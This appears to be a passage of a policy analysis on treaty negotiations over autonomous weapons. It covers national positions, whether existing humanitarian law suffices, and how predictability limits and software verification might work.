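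Stop Killer Robots would also prohibit any autonomous weapon that people cannot meaningfully control. Before the conference, it argued in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026) that governments should act before these weapons become entrenched in military practice. An army that has bought 50,000 drones and trained its crews on them will be reluctant to give them up, so there is good reason to hurry. For the same reason, a treaty may already be too late to influence the states furthest ahead.

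The United States opposed a mandate for binding rules. In September its delegation said the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons, and when states should review modified ones. It asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions, and subgroups for technical and legal questions. Austria had argued earlier in the meeting that, after ten years of discussion, another mandate merely to discuss would settle nothing. The American questions are legitimate, but negotiators could work on them while drafting a protocol.

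Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegation argued that humanitarian law already applies in full and that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide how to exercise it, which would leave other governments with no common standard to hold Russia to.

Israel also opposed the proposal for negotiations. Reports from the conference do not give its reasons, but at earlier meetings it argued that existing law is adequate and that states should keep an open mind about the weapons' possible benefits.

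China said in September that it supports developing rules within the convention, through a mandate acceptable to everyone, but it may support only very narrow rules. In a 2022 paper, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as having several features, including that nobody can switch them off after launch and that they can learn to exceed people's expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so banning only weapons with all these features would leave almost all current designs legal.

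In a statement, the United Kingdom called the convention uniquely suited to the work. It wanted a new mandate with broad support, based on humanitarian law and on legal, military and technical expertise. It did not ask for treaty negotiations in that statement.

Ukraine was among the states that either supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which cites The Guardian. The article does not specify which position Ukraine took. Either is notable because Ukrainian arms makers describe such weapons as a way to keep fighting when Russia jams their radio links. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, so it could bind Ukraine without binding Russia.

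### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty are right that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every attack, and a weapon that nobody can aim at a lawful target is already illegal. Existing law is also enough to condemn a commander who sends a munition down a road that ambulances use, knowing that its target profile matches them. New rules also would not stop a government that ignores the current ones.

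But existing law differs from state to state. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not parties to Additional Protocol I, and governments disagree about how much of it binds non-parties as customary law. Türkiye said expressly that it accepted the experts' wording without acknowledging that the elements reflect settled custom.

Lawyers also disagree about the ICRC's view that users must establish, before activating a weapon, that every possible strike would be lawful. An army that followed this view would have to restrict its munitions much more tightly. The United States concedes that the law is unclear when it asks for several more years to clarify how the law applies, but it does not concede that a treaty is the best way to clarify it.

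The convention's history supports adopting a specific rule. Weapons that cause unnecessary suffering had long been illegal, but lawyers could have argued indefinitely about whether a laser that blinds soldiers was one of them. In 1995 the members adopted a protocol that prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. They didn't need a new moral principle to do this, because the protocol settled how an existing one applied.

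### How much predictability a rule could require

Campaigners argue that without a specific rule, nobody can say how predictable an autonomous weapon must be. Current law does leave this unclear, but the December draft would have too. It would have prohibited a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit "as required by" humanitarian law, which does not specify how much is required. A ban on "unpredictable" weapons has the same problem, because every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable to its user.

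States could set a numerical limit, as they already have for mines. Under the convention's 1996 protocol, no more than 10% of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. Engineers can test whether mines meet these limits because a timer behaves much the same on most ground.

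A classifier's errors depend much more on where the army uses it. Suppose a treaty allowed a munition to fly only if the chance of at least one wrong match was below 10%. The two-hour flight over the supply road has a 6% chance, so it would be legal. If twice as many civilian vehicles used the road, the chance would rise to 11% and the same flight would be illegal. The limit makes sense, but to follow it a commander would need to know both the traffic and the error rate in that day's weather, and nobody outside the army could check either figure.

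Rules on targets, area and time avoid most of this problem. A commander can obey "military radars only" or "no longer than two hours" without calculating a probability, and a court can tell when someone has broken the rule. But such rules are cruder. A ban on targeting people would forbid an attack on soldiers in a trench miles from any civilians, even though the attack might be lawful if none of the soldiers was wounded or surrendering. The same ban would allow a strike on a radar beside a block of flats, unless the ordinary duty of proportionality prevented it. Still, the case for specific limits like these is much stronger than the case for a general standard of predictability.

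### Checking compliance when autonomy is software

Inspectors can count missiles and measure chemicals, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it will wait for its operator's approval. With some drones, such as the Altius, only a rule or software setting keeps a person in charge of the attack, so banning the hardware would also ban piloted drones.

Suppose a treaty let inspectors visit a depot with thousands of drones and compare the software on 300 of them, chosen at random, with an approved version. If all 300 matched, the inspectors could be fairly confident that fewer than about 1% of the drones ran different software. But the army could install different software after the inspectors left. The inspectors would also need to know what the approved version does, which requires tests and probably access to the code. Türkiye has stated that nothing in the experts' report should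 require anyone to share source code or training data. Its concern is partly legitimate, because an enemy who learned how a classifier works could learn how to fool it.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, who support arms control for autonomous weapons, proposed that inspectors check attacks instead of stockpiles. An army would keep a sealed record of each attack, including the human decision to carry it out, with a digital fingerprint to reveal tampering. Inspectors could ask to see the records of suspicious attacks. This would make it hard to invent an approval afterwards, but an army could still record a false one at the time or leave out an attack.

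Captured weapons would provide some independent evidence. If a munition fails to explode, the other side's engineers may recover its memory and find a target profile for people. That would not prove that the munition could attack without approval, since a piloted drone may use the same profile to help its operator aim. The side that found the profile would also have an interest in accusing its enemy.

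A treaty can work without inspectors, but not reliably. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and armies have mostly complied, perhaps because they had little need for the weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has none either, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Autonomous weapons are more useful in battle than blinding lasers, so states would be more tempted to cheat. But the existing laws of war do not provide for routine inspections of targeting software either, so the difficulty of verification is no reason to prefer them to a protocol on autonomous weapons. Governments that intend to comply would still write the protocol into their procurement contracts and orders, and manufacturers could no longer openly sell them prohibited weapons.

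Since states are unlikely to accept inspections soon, they may settle for telling one another what they do. India and the United States both suggested voluntary exchanges on how governments apply the rules, and the American delegation thought these would build confidence. Such exchanges would not expose a government that lied. They would be more useful if governments disclosed how many trials they require before fielding a weapon, how long it may search for targets, and which types it may attack, all of which they could do without handing over any code.
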